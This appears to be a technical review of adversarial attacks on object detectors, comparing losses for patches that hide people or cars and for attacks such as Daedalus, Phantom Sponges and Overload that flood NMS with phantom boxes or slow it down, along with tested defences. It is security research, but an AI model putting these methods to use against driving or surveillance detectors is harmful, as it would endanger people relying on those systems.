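The maximum worked well for Thys and colleagues despite the runner-up problem, probably in part because the same patch appears on every person in every training image. A change that lowers one box's score probably lowers many others, and the top box varies from image to image, so many boxes contribute over a training run. An attack on a single image doesn't have this advantage. However, the patches Thys and colleagues trained transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design.

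### Weighting boxes by their overlap with the object

*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) introduced the IoU-weighted loss in the table. A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The researchers wanted to hide a car by putting an object on its roof. They started with a simulated sphere under 1.5 metres across and moved its 162 corner points to minimise the loss. They found they had to suppress every relevant proposal, and defined relevance by the same two limits of 0.1 as DAG.

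The object hid cars from two versions of the detector PIXOR in 77.3% and 80.9% of cases, from PointPillar in 57.5% and from PointRCNN in only 32.3%. Tu and colleagues think the attack worked less often on PointRCNN because that detector makes a proposal from every LiDAR point. A nearby car reflects many points and so gets many proposals, and suppressing them all is extremely difficult. The results fit this explanation, since the success rate was close to zero near the sensor and rose with distance.

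Some of these detectors first convert the points into a grid of full and empty cells, and gradients can't pass back through that step. For those detectors, Tu and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of 16 shapes and favours those with the lowest loss. The two methods worked about equally well on the version of PIXOR where both were possible. A pre-NMS loss is therefore useful even without gradients, provided the attacker can read the proposals.

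It is less clear that the weighting itself helps. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several losses in one framework in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*. The table shows how much of the original mAP each attack removed, with boxes compared in bird's-eye view. For the two-stage detectors PointRCNN and Voxel R-CNN, they applied the loss to the first stage.

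| Loss | PointPillar (%) | PointRCNN (%) | Voxel R-CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU only | 15.60 | 23.02 | 15.07 |
| Score only | 24.96 | 24.29 | 15.14 |
| Score, weighted by IoU | 25.50 | 24.37 | 15.22 |

Lowering scores generally worked better than moving boxes away from the car, but adding the IoU weights changed the result by less than one point. Cheng and colleagues found no loss that was clearly best. They also tried using the raw output instead of the score, which avoids the flat parts of the sigmoid. The change didn't make the objects transfer better to other LiDAR detectors, although it does help attacks on image classifiers.

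For patches on ordinary photographs, *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* gives more weight to boxes closer to the object, so that poorly fitting boxes don't distort its search for the best patch position.

### When a box remains

A hiding attack can lower a detector's mAP without making any object disappear. In the example, if an attack pushes the scores of A and B below the cutoff but leaves C's score at 0.3, the detector still outputs C. C's IoU with the object is 0.54, so an evaluation that requires an IoU of 0.75 counts the object as missed. But C covers 70% of the object, and a car using the detector would probably brake for it.

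Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, found that when an attack only lowers scores, the best-fitting boxes fall below the cutoff, and boxes with a lower IoU and a moderate score take their place after NMS. The researchers propose a stricter measure, under which an attack succeeds on an image only if at least one person has no overlapping box.

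They first tried minimising IoU alone, which didn't hide a person in even one image. The best IoU fell to about 0.6, but the scores stayed high. Their final loss takes the ten candidates with the highest scores, multiplies each score by the box's IoU with the largest person in the image, and minimises the largest product:

$$L = \max_{i \in \text{top } 10} \; s_i \cdot \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b^*).$$

With the original scores and an object that fills B, the products are 0.48 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.32 for C. The loss therefore applies first to B, the box that fits best, and then to A once B's product falls below 0.48. The runner-up problem remains, but the order of the boxes changes.

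Cao and colleagues compared their method with T-SEA, an earlier attack that lowers objectness and randomly varies the images and the network during training. For patches trained on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, their method raised the strict success rate from 26.03% to 47.46% and lowered the mAP from 53.39% to 27.00%. It also pads some training images to make people appear smaller, so the loss may not account for the whole gain.

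When they trained and tested on a small version of YOLOv3, the new loss cut the mAP from 10.83% to 3.21%, which suggests a stronger attack, but the strict success rate fell from 80.09% to 75.34%. The formula may be partly responsible. A box with a score of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.1 adds a product of only 0.05, even though it is enough to make the attack fail under the strict measure. A hinge loss over every box that touches the person would push that box's score down as hard as any other's.

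### Results in 2025 and 2026

White-box attacks that alter the whole image can now remove almost all of a detector's accuracy. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) does not rely on NMS or region proposals. For each object, it takes the detector's best-fitting boxes, lowers the score of the correct class, raises the score of "background" and pulls the boxes towards a corner of the image. A further loss term concentrates the changes to the image in fine texture. On COCO, the attack reduced Faster R-CNN's AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 50.98% to 0.38%. This AP was at most 5.49% for all nine detectors tested, including one based on transformers.

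Attacking with a patch is harder because it covers only part of the object. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares its patch, TriPatch, with earlier ones on a set of pedestrian photographs. The table gives the mAP with each patch applied, measured against the detector's own boxes on the unaltered images, so 100% would mean the patch had no effect.

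| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv9 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 5.66 | 13.39 | 15.78 | 39.41 |
| T-SEA | 1.73 | 8.76 | 11.89 | 31.16 |
| TriPatch | 0.89 | 6.19 | 6.95 | 28.40 |

The 2019 patch still does well in this comparison, and Faster R-CNN is still the hardest of the four detectors to fool. A printed TriPatch hid volunteers up to 1.5 metres from the camera, but most surveillance cameras are much farther from the people they film.

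Figures from different papers are hard to compare. For T-SEA against YOLOv5, Yan and colleagues report an mAP of 8.76%, while Cao and colleagues report 64.10%, so the test conditions must have differed greatly. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the general difficulty of comparing results to differences in detectors, datasets, measures and attack settings. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark for defences, is a step towards common tests. In its supplement, Zheng (2025) describes 94 types of patch from 13 attack methods and 11 detectors.

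The losses have changed little. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still minimises the maximum objectness, following Thys and colleagues. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) also uses objectness. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) averages the confidence over the detected objects. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defence, describes the typical patch loss as a confidence term plus a term for realistic, printable colours.

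*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that works when the attacker sees only the final list of boxes. The attack queries the detector repeatedly, estimates from the outputs how to change the patch, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. NMS runs inside the detector during every query, so the attack accounts for the effect of NMS without differentiating it.

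### Attacks through a relaxed NMS

Literature searches found no published attack that backpropagates through a relaxed NMS. Some attacks relax a neighbouring step. For example, Gu and colleagues replace the confidence cutoff with a steep sigmoid so they can count boxes, but they don't change the suppression rule.

TriPatch comes closest. Besides lowering the scores and the boxes' IoU with the person, its loss has a term for pairs of high-scoring boxes:

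$$L_{\text{nms}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{P}} \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,\mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_j) - N_t}\right) s_i\, s_j,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs and $N_t$ is the NMS threshold. The logarithm is a smooth stand-in for the overlap test. The term doesn't model the order in which NMS picks boxes, or which boxes survive, so it relaxes one comparison and not the whole procedure.

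Even that comparison has little effect. When the threshold is 0.5, the slope of the logarithm rises only from 0.38 for boxes that don't overlap to 0.62 for identical boxes, so the term penalises all overlap at nearly the same rate, with almost no change at the threshold.

Another problem is that minimising this term makes high-scoring boxes overlap less, which helps them survive NMS, whereas Yan and colleagues want these boxes to suppress each other. In the three-box example, moving B slightly away from A lowers the term and makes NMS keep B. The Daedalus attack reduces overlap on purpose to fill the output with boxes.

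Yan and colleagues report that removing any one of the three terms, including this one, weakened the attack on YOLOv5. Removing this term could weaken the attack even if its overlap part contributes nothing, because the term also contains the product of the two scores and so helps to push them down. A test with the scores held fixed would show whether the overlap part contributes anything.

*Segment and Complete* (2021) provides some indirect evidence on whether a gradient through a discrete step would help an attack. It describes a defence that finds and removes adversarial patches, partly through a discrete search. The paper tests this defence against BPDA attacks that either use an approximate gradient for the search or treat it as non-differentiable. The approximate gradient weakened the attack in most settings and never made it substantially stronger. The search is a different operation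 from NMS, so this doesn't settle the question for detectors.

### Is a pre-NMS loss enough?

A pre-NMS loss is enough, in principle, to hide an object completely. If no candidate box for the object scores high enough to count as a detection before NMS, none will afterward. The same is true of Soft-NMS and GrooMeD-NMS, because they can only lower scores. The attacker also doesn't need to know the detector's NMS threshold, which they would have to assume if they used a relaxed NMS rule.

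Lowering the scores of boxes that NMS would delete helps the attack, because those boxes can replace the ones it removes. This answers the main objection to such a loss, which is that it wastes part of the perturbation on those boxes. In the three-box example, B can be ignored only while A survives. The attacker has to remove A, and so must also lower B's score, even with a relaxed NMS. The same applies to PointRCNN's many proposals. DAG's results also count against the objection, because the attack became stronger when it included thousands of proposals that NMS would normally have deleted.

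The objection is stronger when the attacker wants to hide only one of two people. Suppose A and C are each on a different person and B lies halfway between them. To hide C's person by lowering scores, the attacker has to bring C's score from 0.60 to below 0.25. Alternatively, the attacker can raise B's score from 0.80 to 0.91, which makes NMS delete both A and C. The remaining box can count as a detection of only one person. Minimising the sum of the scores would lower B's score instead of raising it.

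A relaxed NMS could give a gradient in the right direction, but not every version does. In the matrix formula without grouping, the derivative of C's rescore with respect to B's score is −0.54, so an attacker who wants to lower C's rescore would raise B's score. In GrooMeD-NMS, this derivative is zero because C is in a separate group from A and B.

The attacker can get the same result without any relaxation by running NMS, noticing that B could win, and adding a term that raises B's score. Cao and Johnson do something similar when they give chosen candidates their own targets. The limitation therefore applies to losses that only lower scores, not to all pre-NMS losses. The trick also needs a suitable box between two people standing close together, and it would fail under the strict measure of Cao and colleagues because B overlaps both of them.

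## Losses that make boxes survive suppression

To hide an object, an attacker must lower the score of every candidate box on it. An attacker can instead try to get as many candidates as possible through NMS, so that thousands of false boxes bury the correct detections. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), a paper on defending detectors, credits the Daedalus attack of Wang and colleagues as the first to exploit NMS in this way. The name refers to the maze of false detections it creates.

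Like the hiding attacks, Daedalus computes its loss on the candidate boxes. It does not use a softened version of NMS or estimate the gradient of NMS.

### The condition for survival

Let $s_i$ be the confidence score of candidate $i$, $t$ the cutoff and $N_t$ the NMS threshold. Greedy NMS keeps every candidate of a class exactly when

$$\min_i s_i \ge t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{i \ne j} \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_j) < N_t.$$

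NMS removes at least one box if any two overlap by more than the threshold, and none otherwise, regardless of how the scores are ordered. An attacker who wants every box to survive can therefore ignore that order, which Kumar and colleagues could not soften successfully.

Scores and overlaps change gradually with the image, so a loss that raises scores and lowers overlaps has useful gradients, even for candidates below the cutoff. Those candidates get no gradient from a loss on the final list of detections.

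### Three losses

Wang and colleagues proposed three losses. Each averages over the $n$ candidates of a targeted class, and the attack can target several classes by averaging again over those. The first loss combines confidence with pairwise IoU:

$$f_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl[(s_i - 1)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_j)\Bigr].$$

The squared term pulls every score towards 1, and the second term lowers the average overlap. Of the three losses, this one is closest to the condition for survival, but the average can fall while one pair stays above the NMS threshold. The loss also keeps reducing the overlap of pairs that are already below the threshold.

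The second loss replaces the IoU with two quantities that affect it, the size of the boxes and the distance between their centres:

$$f_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl[(s_i - 1)^2 + \Bigl(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{1}{(x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_i - y_j)^2}\Bigr].$$

Here $w_i$ and $h_i$ are the width and height of a box, $W$ and $H$ are those of the image, and $(x_i, y_i)$ is the centre of the box. The last term is large when two centres are close together. (A program has to leave out the pairing of each box with itself, where the distance is zero.)

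The third loss drops the distances and keeps only confidence and area:

$$f_3 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl[(s_i - 1)^2 + \Bigl(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The reasoning is that boxes with different centres stop overlapping once they are small enough.

The losses also require different amounts of computation. If all 10,647 of YOLOv3's candidate boxes belong to one class, $f_1$ requires computing the IoU of about 57 million pairs and $f_2$ requires as many distances, while $f_3$ requires only 10,647 areas.

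### Shrinking the three boxes

In the three-box example, A suppresses B at an NMS threshold of 0.5 because their IoU is 0.54. Suppose an attack halves the sides of every box from 10 units to 5 without moving the centres. A and B are still offset by 3 units, but their intersection is now 10 and their union is 40, so their IoU is 0.25. B and C also have an IoU of 0.25, and A and C no longer touch. All three boxes therefore survive with their scores unchanged.

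However, area is only a rough guide to overlap. Halving the boxes' height but not their width halves their areas, yet the IoU of A and B is still 0.54. Shrinking two boxes with the same centre by the same factor also leaves their IoU unchanged. An 8 × 8 box inside a 10 × 10 box has an IoU of 0.64 with it, as does a 4 × 4 box inside a 5 × 5 box.

### Which loss worked best

Daedalus creates an adversarial image by minimising the size of the perturbation plus a constant times the loss. It adjusts the constant in up to five rounds of search. The attack succeeds on an image if the loss falls by at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its starting value, so a higher $\gamma$ means a stronger attack. At $\gamma = 0.7$, for example, the loss has to fall to 30% of its starting value or less.

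Wang and colleagues tried each loss on ten COCO images against YOLOv3.

| Loss | Success at strength 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: pairwise IoU | 100% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 2,376 |
| $f_2$: area and distance | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 1,549 |
| $f_3$: area only | 100% | 100% | 70% | 40% | 1,337 |

The crudest loss had the highest success rate and the shortest running time, so they used it for the rest of their experiments. It still took 22 minutes per image, compared with 40 for $f_1$. The gap is much smaller than one would expect from the number of pairs, probably because a graphics processor computes the pairs in parallel and running the network takes much of the time.

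The success rates are harder to interpret because each loss has a different criterion for success. Suppose the three boxes are in an image of 20 × 20 units and their scores stay the same. Halving their sides lowers $f_1$ by 54%, not counting each box's overlap with itself, but lowers $f_3$ by 44%. At a strength of 0.5, the same boxes would count as a success with $f_1$ and a failure with $f_3$.

On a real image, the scores probably matter more than the overlaps. Most candidates start with a score near zero, so each adds almost 1 to the confidence term, while a box a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the image adds only 0.004 to the area term. A 70% fall in $f_3$ therefore mostly reflects higher scores, and is roughly what would happen if every candidate's score rose from 0 to 0.45. Counting the boxes that survived NMS would have compared the losses more fairly. There were also only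 ten images, so the difference between 70% and 40% is just three images.

There are still reasons to expect area to be easier to optimise:

- With $f_1$, the boxes pull against each other. Moving B away from A moves it towards C, and for these three boxes the two effects cancel exactly. If a small box lies inside a large one, their IoU is the ratio of their areas, so the gradient also enlarges the large box, which may then overlap others.
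- With $f_2$, the distance term has little room to work. The sigmoid in YOLOv3's formula keeps each centre within its grid cell. In a 416-pixel image the cells are 32, 16 or 8 pixels wide, so the grid fixes most of the distance between two centres.
- With $f_3$, each box has a target that doesn't depend on any other box, and the exponential in YOLOv3's formula for width and height lets a box shrink almost to nothing.

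A vanishing gradient is a less convincing explanation for the weakness of $f_1$. *Focaler-IoU* (2024) notes, in a review of losses for training detectors, that a loss based on IoU has no gradient when two boxes don't overlap. This is a problem when the loss is meant to move a box onto an object. Daedalus is designed to move boxes apart, so a pair that doesn't overlap needs no further change.

Some later papers describe Daedalus as if it used $f_1$, but its main experiments used $f_3$. Nguyen and colleagues write that it minimises the IoU of each pair of boxes, and Chen and colleagues criticise the amount of computation needed to calculate gradients for all the pairs.

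### Area against overlap in a later attack

Box area became a common stand-in for overlap. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) used it in an attack meant to slow detectors down. They average the area, without squaring it, over the candidates that pass the confidence cutoff. They point out that smaller boxes lower the IoU and leave room in the image for more phantom boxes, but warn that giving the area term too much weight may reduce the number of candidates that reach NMS.

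In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) restored the average pairwise IoU in place of the area and compared the two versions on YOLOv5. The table of overlaps for $n$ boxes has $n^2$ entries and sometimes needed more memory than they had. They used the area for those images, so their version mixes the two measures.

Schoof and colleagues' headline result is that switching from the area version to IoU increased the running time of NMS on the small YOLOv5 model by 550%, from 0.8 to 5.2 milliseconds. In that setting, the area version had failed, adding almost no phantom boxes. In the other seven settings for that model, the change in running time ranged from −25% to +74%, with an increase in four of them. Schoof and colleagues saw little difference on the smallest model.

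On the two smallest models, the area version failed in three settings, all with the higher of the two area weights tested, while the IoU version failed in none. In all seven other settings for the small model, the IoU version also preserved more of the original detections. This may be because the area term shrinks every box that passes the cutoff, including the correct ones, while the IoU term has no effect on a box that overlaps no other box.

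The area loss takes little compute and is usually good enough, but it needs a carefully chosen weight. These results suggest that it isn't better than the IoU loss in general.

### Effect on YOLOv3

In the main tests, Wang and colleagues attacked all 80 COCO classes at once. They used ten images at each strength, and 100 images at strengths of 0.3 and 0.7. The $L_2$ version of the attack limits the total size of the perturbation, and the $L_0$ version limits the number of pixels it changes.

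At least 90% of the detections were false at every NMS threshold tested, even at the lowest attack strength of 0.1. The share reached 99.9% in the strongest attacks. The mAP fell from between 45% and 59% to at most 17.8%, and to zero at attack strengths above 0.2.

In one test, YOLOv3 returned 812 boxes for 100 ordinary images and 286,469 for the attacked versions. The average rose from about 8 boxes per image to 2,865, which is 27% of all the candidates. Even if the detector had still found 8 real objects in each attacked image, 99.7% of its boxes would have been false.

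Daedalus lowers mAP both by adding extra boxes and by making the boxes on real objects fit badly. Extra boxes alone don't explain an mAP of zero, since a correct detection that ranks below them still adds a little. But the attack's loss also shrinks every candidate box of the targeted classes. If an object exactly fills B and the attack halves B's sides, the box is still centred on the object but has an IoU of only 0.25 with it. An evaluation that requires an IoU of 0.5 then counts the object as missed.

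The results also make the differences between the losses less important. All three succeeded on every image up to a strength of 0.3, and with $f_3$ the mAP was already zero by that strength. An attacker who only wants to make the detector useless has little reason to use a higher strength.

### How visible the changes are

A higher strength also requires a much larger perturbation. The table gives the average distortion for the ten images at each strength.

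| Strength | $L_2$ version | $L_0$ version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 131 | 88 |
| 0.3 | 97 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 345 | 736 |
| 0.7 | 1,835 | 1,992 |
| 0.9 | 14,391 | none found |

Wang and colleagues call the required distortion imperceptible but don't explain the units. A 416 × 416 colour image has 519,168 values between 0 and 1, so the ordinary $L_2$ norm of the distortion could not exceed 721. If the figures are squared norms, 97 corresponds to a typical change of about 3.5 brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see. At a strength of 0.9, the typical change would be about 42 levels, which would be easy to notice.

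Changing only a few pixels worked poorly. Wang and colleagues explain that each grid cell detects objects in its own part of the image, so a cell whose pixels stay the same still produces normal boxes that NMS can filter. The $L_0$ version therefore ended up altering most of the pixels.

### Why changing the NMS threshold barely helps

Raising the NMS threshold makes NMS delete fewer boxes, so it can't remove phantom boxes that already survive. Wang and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. Higher thresholds slightly reduced the share of false detections in weak attacks but hardly affected it in strong attacks. The slight reduction may have occurred because a few correct boxes survived that NMS would have deleted at lower thresholds.

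A lower threshold is the more natural defence, but their tests didn't cover it. An attacker could respond by making the three boxes narrower. If each box has width $w$ and neighbouring boxes are 3 units apart, the IoU of neighbours is $(w-3)/(w+3)$, and all three survive if $w$ is below the limit in the table.

| NMS threshold | Limit on width |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 |

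At a width of 3 or less, the boxes don't overlap and survive at any threshold above zero. Lowering the threshold would stop a weak attack that leaves some overlap, and remove some of the boxes that share a centre. But a stronger attack can shrink the boxes further, and a lower threshold also removes correct detections in every crowded scene. A threshold of 0.5 already deleted more than 9% of the perfect boxes in the CrowdHuman simulation.

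### Soft-NMS

Soft-NMS has the same weakness because it also relies on overlap, so it has no effect on boxes that don't touch. After the attack halves the three boxes, the largest IoU is 0.25. Linear decay with a threshold of 0.5 then changes no scores. Gaussian decay with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives final scores of 0.90 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.53 for C, whereas before the attack it cut B's score to 0.25.

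Wang and colleagues tested the attack on YOLOv3 with both forms of Soft-NMS. Every detection was false at all strengths of the $L_0$ attack and at strengths above 0.2 of the $L_2$ attack. They used only one randomly chosen image, so the test shows that the attack can work against Soft-NMS but not how often. The geometry is stronger evidence, because any rule that suppresses boxes based only on their overlap must leave boxes that don't overlap untouched.

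### Other detectors and printed posters

Daedalus needs only the positions, sizes and scores of the candidate boxes, so it applies to various detectors. Wang and colleagues used it to attack YOLOv3, RetinaNet and SSD. They expected adversarial images to transfer poorly between detectors built on different image networks, so they also averaged the loss over all three to make images that work against each.

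They argue that such an image could break 54.9% of the object detection projects on GitHub. They based this figure on project descriptions and didn't test the projects. Of the 1,696 descriptions they searched, 931 mainly mention one of the three detectors. An attack on one of those projects would be white-box only if the project used the same trained weights, which many but not all do. They also tested the images on the same three detectors used to make them, so the experiment doesn't show transfer to an unfamiliar detector.

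For a physical test, they filmed an indoor scene and optimised a poster over the video frames, randomly varying its size, rotation and position. They also added a term that favoured printable colours. Checking only 0.1% to 1% of the poster's pixels was enough for this term and saved a lot of computation. The largest poster worked at distances of 0.2 to 1.8 metres and up to 19.5 degrees to either side, and the smallest at 0.12 to 1.2 metres and up to 16.5 degrees. Those distances suit one of their examples, a camera that records items going into a storeroom, better than a car or a street camera. *Latency NMS Attacks*, a later evaluation of attacks on NMS, found very limited effects in realistic deployments.

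### Filtering out small boxes

Because Daedalus shrinks boxes, Wang and colleagues tested discarding small ones as a defence. They compared the sizes of normal and adversarial boxes, chose a minimum size between them, and applied it to ten attacked images. The filter barely changed the share of false detections or the mAP. A size filter can remove phantom boxes, but it can't restore the correct boxes that the attack has shrunk. It would also remove genuine detections of small or distant objects.

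MagNet, a defence that uses a neural network to clean the image before detection, restored the mAP somewhat, but it stayed below 45% when a correct box needed an IoU of 0.5, and below 30% when it needed 0.75. More than 60% of the detections were still false. MagNet can also raise an alarm if cleaning changes an image a lot, but the change increased only at attack strengths of 0.5 and above, well beyond the strength needed to bring the mAP to zero.

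## Losses that count boxes, and attacks that slow detectors down

An attacker can slow a detector down by getting false boxes into NMS, which has to compare them with one another even if none reach the detector's output. Daedalus raises the scores of candidate boxes and shrinks them so that they survive NMS, but a latency attack may need only the higher scores.

### Why the running time depends on the image

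YOLO's network does the same number of calculations for every image of a given size. Shapira and colleagues first tried to slow down the network with an older method that increases the number of active neurons. This failed because most of the neurons were already active on ordinary images. They then turned to NMS because its workload varies with the image.

Chen and colleagues approximate the running time for $n$ admitted candidates as

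$$T(n) \approx \begin{cases} \alpha n^2 & \text{if } n > N, \\ T_{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$, $N$ and $T_{\text{base}}$ depend mainly on the hardware. Below $N$, fixed overheads take up most of the time, so a few hundred phantom boxes make little difference. Above it, doubling the number of candidates makes NMS take about four times as long. (Shapira and colleagues call the worst case factorial, but it is quadratic, since NMS compares each pair at most once.)

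The classes of the phantom boxes can also affect how long NMS takes. If 20,000 boxes all belong to one class, NMS has about 200 million pairs to compare. If they are spread evenly over COCO's 80 classes and the software handles each class separately, it has only 2.5 million. Shapira and colleagues therefore aimed their attack at a single class, cars. This slowed class-by-class NMS far more than an attack with no target class. Targeting a class made little difference with software that shifts boxes of different classes apart and runs NMS once on all of them.

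### A smooth stand-in for the count

With a confidence cutoff $t$, the number of candidates that enter NMS is

$$n = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i > t],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the score is above the cutoff and 0 if it isn't. The count is piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The measured running time has no usable derivative either, and Chen and colleagues point out that it also varies with scheduling and the processor's cache.

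Shapira and colleagues replace the count with a hinge loss, averaged over the set $\mathcal{C}$ of all candidates:

$$L_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \max(0,\, t - s_i).$$

This loss raises every score below the cutoff, and the other scores contribute nothing to it. The hinge loss that hides objects does the reverse, lowering every score above the cutoff. Chen and colleagues instead maximise $\sum_i F(s_i)$, where $F$ can be any increasing function.

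As with the losses that hide objects, the choice of function matters because the sigmoid is nearly flat where its output is close to 0. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the raw outputs of four candidates, with a cutoff of 0.25. It leaves out the averaging and treats each score as a single sigmoid.

| Quantity | Score 0.90 | Score 0.20 | Score 0.10 | Score 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
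| Exact count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Sum of scores | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Sum of logarithms of scores | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Shapira and colleagues argue that their loss favours candidates far below the cutoff because it stops at the cutoff. But the loss still pushes a candidate at 0.02 much less strongly than one at 0.20, and most candidates on an ordinary image score close to zero. Using a logarithm in the loss would make the push stronger for the lower-scoring candidate.

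Chen and colleagues raise a candidate box's objectness even after the box has passed the cutoff. This raises its score for every class at once, which they say speeds up the search because one box can have several labels.

### Keeping the real objects in the output

If a latency attack also makes most of the real objects disappear, somebody is likely to notice. Shapira and colleagues therefore add two terms to the hinge in their attack, Phantom Sponges:

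$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{count}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{keep}}.$$

The second is the average box area, the term that Schoof and colleagues later replaced with IoU. The third compares $D$, the detector's final boxes on the unaltered image, with $D'$, its final boxes on the altered one:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \Bigl(1 - \max_{d' \in D'} \mathrm{IoU}(d, d')\Bigr).$$

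Computing this term requires running NMS at every step of the attack. Like any loss on the final list of boxes, the term gives no gradient to a correct box that NMS deleted because of a phantom box.

Phantom Sponges is a universal attack, meaning it adds one fixed pattern to every image. Shapira and colleagues computed the pattern from 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others. The table shows results for a small version of YOLOv5 on Berkeley DeepDrive street scenes, with $\lambda_2 = 10$ and $\lambda_3 = 1 - \lambda_1$. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the $L_2$ size of the pattern.

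| Setting | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time (ms) | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 2.2 | 100% |
| $\varepsilon = 30$, $\lambda_1 = 0.6$ | 9,000 | 13 | 77% |
| $\varepsilon = 70$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ | 19,200 | 37.1 | 18% |

With a nonzero $\lambda_3$, the attack put its phantom boxes near the edges of the image, because the cars and people are mostly in the middle. If $\lambda_1$ was too low, the third term dominated and the attack added no pattern. Random noise of the same size did not create large numbers of boxes, and it slightly shortened the NMS time.

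In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi get a similar result without the third term. They found that a horizontal band covering 30% of the image contained over 71% of the objects in the same street scenes. Their attack, Groundswell, keeps the hinge and the area term but alters only the strips above and below such a band. After each round, it widens or narrows the band until the band contains a chosen share of the original detections.

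For a target of 80%, Groundswell sent 13,000 candidates into NMS and preserved 64% of the original objects. At a comparable setting, Phantom Sponges sent 13,300 and preserved 63%. Groundswell's advantage is that its pattern takes less computation. Each pass through the training images took about 50 seconds instead of 250, with half the processor use. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed band has a drawback, because a camera at a different height or angle would have its objects in a different part of the image.

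In Overload, Chen and colleagues also control where the boxes appear, but mainly to create more of them. Their spatial attention method divides the image into a grid and gives each cell a weight, which it lowers if the cell already holds many boxes or if the attack can't produce more there. At each step, the attack multiplies each pixel's gradient by the weight of its cell. Because a simple rule sets the weights, spatial attention can use the exact number of boxes without differentiating it.

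### Does overlap affect the running time?

The area term in Phantom Sponges reflects a belief that boxes slow NMS down more if they survive it. Chen and colleagues dispute this. They timed NMS on artificial boxes and found that the time depended mostly on the number of boxes entering. With $b$ for the number that leave, they fitted the formula

$$T = s\,(n^2 + b\,n),$$

where $s$ is a constant. If 20,000 boxes enter, an increase in survivors from 2,000 to 20,000 raises the time by a factor of only 1.8. Increasing the number of entering boxes tenfold, with the same share surviving, raises it by a factor of 100.

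They then varied the NMS threshold, which changes how many boxes survive, on images they had attacked with Overload. These are the median times for the small YOLOv5 model on a Jetson NX, a compact Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. The times include running the network.

| NMS threshold | Boxes entering | Boxes leaving | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,579 | 550 | 200.0 |
| 0.45 | 24,000 | 2,250 | 217.8 |
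| 0.80 | 24,345 | 12,504 | 234.7 |
| 1.00 | 24,381 | 24,381 | 245.4 |

The number of surviving boxes grew 44-fold, but the time rose by less than a quarter. Chen and colleagues conclude that terms for overlap or area only increase the time or memory an attack needs. When they added an area term to Overload, the time to compute 16 attacked images rose from 180 to 240 seconds and the results did not improve. A pairwise IoU term ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte graphics card.

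Their data for the smallest YOLOv5 model are less clear. At the 75th percentile, the time was 62.6 ms when 540 boxes survived and 210.8 ms when 21,748 survived, although about the same number entered in both cases. At the median, the time was shorter with a threshold of 0.80 than with 0.45, which neither explanation predicts.

Schoof and colleagues tested their IoU version of Phantom Sponges, and their measurements mostly support Chen and colleagues. For each model size, the table compares the area-term setting and the IoU-term setting that sent the most similar numbers of candidates into NMS.

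| YOLOv5 model | Area term | IoU term |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,526 candidates, 2.0 ms | 4,543 candidates, 2.1 ms |
| Small | 5,850 candidates, 2.2 ms | 5,807 candidates, 2.1 ms |
| Medium | 8,424 candidates, 3.4 ms | 8,407 candidates, 3.4 ms |
| Large | 10,850 candidates, 5.3 ms | 10,876 candidates, 5.3 ms |

In these pairs, the choice of term made almost no difference to the NMS time when the candidate counts were equal. But another pair of settings for the large model took 6.4 and 7.7 ms with about 12,600 candidates each. Schoof and colleagues also don't report how many boxes survived, so the two terms may have left similar numbers.

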